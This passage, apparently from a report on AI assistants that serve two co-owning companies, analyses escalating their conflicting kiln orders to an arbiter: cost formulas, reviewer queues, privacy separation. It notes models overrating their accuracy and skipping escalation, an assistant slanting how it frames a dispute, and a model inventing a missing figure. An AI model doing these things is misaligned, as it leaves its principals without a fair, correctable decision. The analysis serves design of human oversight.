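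*SARC* (2026), a related framework, requires every principal who must authorize an action to consent to it, unless the organization has specified otherwise. The language model may not settle conflicts between principals silently; the organization must either set a rule in advance or escalate. SARC also rejects letting agents negotiate a conflict in ordinary language, on the ground that nobody could audit the result. That restriction is too strict for A and B, whose directors can negotiate in person and then record what they agreed.

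In *Harness-MU*, Fan, Nie and Dai (2026) built software that runs outside the model and enforces rules about users. When users' instructions conflicted, the software raised the accuracy of one small OpenAI model from 31% to 78%. But it settles conflicts by giving each user a fixed level of authority and following the user who ranks highest.

Harness-MU's formula shows why this cannot help equals. The assistant must satisfy every essential goal of every user at the highest level present:

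for every goal g in G*, the action must satisfy g

G* is the combined list of those users' essential goals. If both directors have level 10, G* requires the kiln to be both running and shut on 20 September, so no action is allowed. A and B could avoid this by giving B level 9, but that would settle the dispute in A's favor before anyone had considered the kiln.

### What should the arbiter receive?

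*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) describes three AI systems that companies already use to pass work to people. Microsoft Copilot Studio transfers a conversation to a human representative with its full history, Intercom's Fin can add a summary for the employee who takes over, and Salesforce's Agentforce lets a representative continue the same email thread. These handoffs mainly continue a conversation, and the product documentation does not describe checking whether the person taking over has understood it. None of the systems is presented as a way to settle a dispute between equal principals.

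An arbiter needs a clear request for help as well as a transcript. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tested coding agents on tasks with obstacles they could not remove themselves, and judged their requests for help. A useful request described the obstacle, the work already done, the help needed, and the condition under which the agent could resume. About 74% of the requests were sufficient, and the rest were partly sufficient. The agents usually described the obstacle well but often left out what they had already fixed or checked.

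A model that frequently asks for help does not necessarily ask well. Kimi K2.5 escalated in 82% of runs, but only 53% of its requests were sufficient. Qwen 30B escalated in 20% of runs, but 87% of its requests were sufficient. Kimi still produced a sufficient request in about 43% of all runs, compared with 17% for Qwen, so a buyer who looked only at the quality of requests would choose the wrong model.

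For the kiln, the assistant could fill in the same four items and add what a dispute requires:

- Obstacle: the two orders diverge on 20 September.
- Work done: the kiln is booked to shut for two weeks from 6 September, and nobody has ordered parts for a redesign.
- Question: will a new lining alone bring the powder below 20 parts per million?
- Condition for resuming: the engineer's signed answer, due by 13 September.
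- Each director's position, in the director's own words.
- The contract terms that give the engineer authority, and the interim rule in force.

### When is a conflict worth an arbiter's time?

Suppose the assistant could either choose between the two orders itself or call an arbiter. Let p be the chance that the arbiter would reverse its choice, L the loss if that choice is wrong, c the arbiter's cost and d the cost of delay. If the arbiter is always right, choosing alone costs p × L on average, while calling the arbiter costs c + d. The assistant should escalate when:

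p × L > c + d

The table applies this to the kiln redesign and to a $3,000 order for the ceramic trays that carry powder through the kiln. Each director has told the assistant to order the trays from a different supplier.

| | Ceramic trays | Kiln redesign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the assistant would choose | A's supplier | A new lining only |
| Chance that the arbiter would reverse it (p) | 40% | 25% |
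| Loss if the choice is wrong (L) | $600 | $3 million, mostly from a second shutdown |
| Expected loss from choosing alone (p × L) | $240 | $750,000 |
| Arbiter's cost (c) | $300 | $40,000 |
| Cost of delay (d) | $100 | $150,000, for one extra week with the kiln idle |
| Total cost of escalating (c + d) | $400 | $190,000 |
| Escalate? | No | Yes |

The assistant should escalate the redesign to an arbiter unless the chance of a reversal is below about 6%. It is less sure of its choice of trays, but the stakes are so low that an arbiter would cost more than the expected loss from a wrong choice.

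*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same rule without counting delay separately. If an error costs four times as much as a human's time, an agent should escalate whenever it is less than 75% sure of its answer. The researchers tested eight models on real human decisions, such as whether a lender had approved a loan, and told each model how accurate a simple prediction would be. GPT-5-mini sent half of its cases to a human when that accuracy was about 53%, while Llama 4 Maverick did so at 92%. Two companies using different models could therefore get very different numbers of escalations from the same disputes.

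The models also overrated their own accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and task conditions. This overconfidence could easily change the result for the kiln. If the assistant put p at 5% instead of 25%, it would calculate an expected loss of $150,000 and would not call the engineer.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju improved the decisions by stating the costs and letting the models reason for longer. GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices rose from 65% to 87%. They also trained a small model that was right almost every time, but it needed to be told how accurate the prediction was. Without that figure, it made one up, and its score fell to about 84%.

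A and B should therefore base p on a record of past disputes. If engineers had reversed 12 of the assistant's last 50 proposals about the kiln, 24% would be a reasonable starting point. A and B should also send the engineer a few randomly chosen cases that the assistant would have handled alone, to learn how often it is wrong about those.

Arbiters make mistakes too. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) compares the senior decider's reliability with the agent's, and *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) adds the reviewer's expected errors to the cost of review. If the assistant is right 75% of the time and the engineer 95%, calling the engineer raises the chance of a correct decision by 20 percentage points, rather than the 25 points expected if the engineer were always right. The benefit for the kiln falls from $750,000 to $600,000, which is still well above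 the cost.

The cost of delay depends on when the assistant asks. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, show that an agent can do better by asking earlier when it has other work to do while it waits. The kiln dispute starts five weeks before the shutdown and seven weeks before the orders diverge, so the engineer can finish while the plant carries on as usual. If the assistant waited until 20 September to ask, the kiln would sit idle for 21 days, at a cost of $450,000.

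The formula ignores the principals' right to decide for themselves. A and B might prefer to argue about the trays for a week, even if that costs more than the trays, and they are entitled to because they own the plant. A result below the threshold means only that an arbiter would cost too much. The assistant still has no authority to choose unless the companies have agreed that it may do so for small orders.

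The formula also combines the two companies' gains and losses. If a choice moved $500,000 from A to B and left the plant no better or worse off, the plant's loss would be zero and the assistant would not escalate, even though A would want a hearing. The companies should let either director demand an arbiter when that director's company stands to lose more than a set amount, whatever the formula recommends.

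### Who gives the arbiter authority?

Escalation works within one company because the agent can usually find a manager with authority over everyone involved. At the plant, nobody has authority over both A and B. If the assistant emails an engineer on its own initiative, the engineer's reply is only an opinion, and B can ignore it.

The companies have to create that authority in advance, and their contract should say what the assistant does with the arbiter's decision. Otherwise they could repeat the Ringling case, where the arbitrator could not carry out his decision. A suitable clause might read: "If the companies give the assistant incompatible orders, it shall follow the steps in this schedule. Both companies shall treat the decision of the engineer or tribunal named here as their joint instruction to the assistant, and neither may cancel it alone."

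The developer would also have to build this into the software that controls the kiln's schedule, so that a director could not cancel the decision with a later message. MPAC includes a similar protection. A participant who claims to be the arbiter but was not given that role under the session's rules gets only an ordinary participant's powers.

If A and B haven't agreed on an arbiter, the procedure ends after mediation. The assistant can then pause the disputed work and tell both directors that nobody has the power to decide. The kiln may stay idle, but the directors will know why and can still appoint an arbiter.

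### Does waiting favor one side?

As in the budget dispute, an interim rule usually favors whoever wants the least change. MPAC's freeze does this because a director who likes the current schedule can dispute any new one and let the time limit pass. A rule that always restarted the kiln after two weeks would give B the same advantage in every argument about maintenance.

A fixed timetable limits the advantage but doesn't remove it. The companies could also choose different interim rules for different subjects, for example letting production continue during a dispute about output but stopping it during a dispute about safety. Like the standard for the budget, these rules are easiest to agree on at the start.

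The rule should also cover an arbiter who never answers. In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), an agent can ask a person a question with a set of possible answers and a default that applies if nobody replies in time. A default works for choosing between two delivery slots, but for the kiln it would let one company win because the engineer didn't reply. It would be better to pass the question to a replacement engineer.

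A director can also escalate as a tactic. B might object to every schedule that A proposes, knowing that each objection ties up A's staff for a week. To discourage this, A and B could agree that the losing side pays the arbiter's fee and that neither can reopen a question without new facts. They should also watch for the chilling and narcotic effects seen in labor disputes, which easy access to an arbiter can cause.

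A $300 fee won't deter B from objecting to a shutdown if a week's delay earns it $50,000. The arbiter should therefore be able to make B pay for the delay if its objection had no reasonable basis.

### Who describes the dispute?

The assistant could influence the result without deciding anything. B's proposal sounds sensible if the assistant asks the engineer, "Will the cheaper repair meet the specification?", but A's sounds better if it asks, "Should the companies fix the underlying problem while the kiln is open?" How it classifies the dispute matters just as much, because that determines whether the dispute goes to the engineer or to arbitrators.

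*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) examines a related risk, that firm restrictions weaken when one agent hands work to another. In its experiment, a reviewer sees the full policy, a second step writes a handoff, and a third chooses an action without seeing the full policy. The engineer, reading only the assistant's summary, would be in the same position as the third step. If the summary turned "the powder must not exceed 20 parts per million" into "the target is 20", the engineer might accept 21.

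The remedy is for the assistant to write as little as possible itself. It can forward both orders and the contract's specification unaltered, and let each director add a page of argument. Both directors should have two working days to correct the question before the assistant sends it. If they can't agree on whether it is technical or legal, a neutral lawyer can decide in a day or two. The assistant should also leave out any recommendation, because people often defer too readily to a machine's suggestion. Syed and colleagues list this tendency, called automation bias, among the main weaknesses of human review.

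These safeguards take far too much staff time for a dispute over $3,000 of trays, but they make sense for the few disputes a year that justify hiring an engineer.

### Can people keep up with thousands of small conflicts?

An assistant that handles hundreds of orders a day could produce more questions than an arbiter can answer. *SARC* simulated a purchasing agent that had to refer certain orders to a person, such as those from new suppliers. The agent escalated about 160 of 1,000 orders, and two reviewers averaging six minutes per case were busy only 42% of the time. These were routine approvals, not disputes between equals, but the same method of calculating waiting times applies to both.

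*SARC* warns that waits grow much faster than the workload as reviewers approach their limit. A standard queueing formula, which assumes that cases arrive at random and vary in length, gives these waits for the same two reviewers:

| Cases per hour | Share of reviewers' time in use | Average wait before review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8.4 | 42% | 1.3 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 26 minutes |
| 19.8 | 99% | 4.9 hours |

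Between the last two rows, the number of cases rises by 10%, but the wait becomes more than 11 times as long. Overworked reviewers may also start approving cases without reading them, which Syed and colleagues call approval fatigue.

If reviewers have time for only some cases, *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* recommends sending those with the largest expected saving, which in the formula above is p × L − c − d. This is a sensible start, but it scores each case separately. Wang and colleagues prove that no such ranking is always best when several agents wait for the same person, because answering one question delays the others. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, it cut total costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules. The method assumes that the system knows or can estimate the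 chances and costs involved, which would be hard for a new type of dispute.

Choosing cases by their value also means that arbiters never hear the small ones. If the plant orders trays 400 times a year and the assistant always follows A, a $600 mistake on each order could add up to $240,000. If there is a 40% chance that an arbiter would reverse that choice, the expected loss is $96,000, far more than the $400 cost of asking once. The assistant should therefore group similar conflicts and ask for one ruling, such as which supplier to use for all trays this year.

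A standing rule can settle many of the remaining conflicts. For orders below $5,000, A and B could take turns choosing each month, with a limit on the yearly total so that neither company splits a large purchase into small ones. Frequent escalations can also be a sign of a badly written rule. *CHAP* has agents record why they declined to act, such as conflicting policies or a limit on their authority, so that managers can see which rules cause the most trouble.

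### Could the procedure leak private information?

B's director might tell the assistant privately that B needs the kiln in October to supply an important customer. If the notice to A includes this, A learns how much B would pay to avoid a long shutdown. Even if the assistant doesn't disclose the information, it might use it when describing the dispute.

The software can keep the two directors' information apart. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, each user has a private session with the assistant, and other users see only what that user shares. However, the same model reads all the sessions, and its privacy scores got worse over repeated rounds. *Harness-MU* goes further by writing each user's reply in a separate process that does not see the other users' histories. A final check then blocks any reply containing a listed secret.

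Fan and colleagues recorded no leaks with this system across four models. It used about five times as much text per scenario as a single assistant, but finished 11% sooner because its processes ran at the same time. The final check searches for particular words, so it could miss a secret the assistant paraphrased. If it searched for "October delivery", a reply saying that B would be under pressure in the autumn might get through.

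In the kiln case, the process that writes to the engineer should have access only to the shared orders, the contract and the statements the directors submit. Both companies should receive everything the engineer receives. Private information should go to the human mediator instead.

Secrecy can make the arbiter's job harder. *Trilemma* (2026) had AI agents represent colleagues who wanted the same place on a team. In one run, two agents referred the decision to a third person, Mary, without giving a reason. That protected their users' privacy, but the other team still ended up without a data scientist. If B wants the engineer or a tribunal to consider its October customer, it will have to tell A about the customer too.
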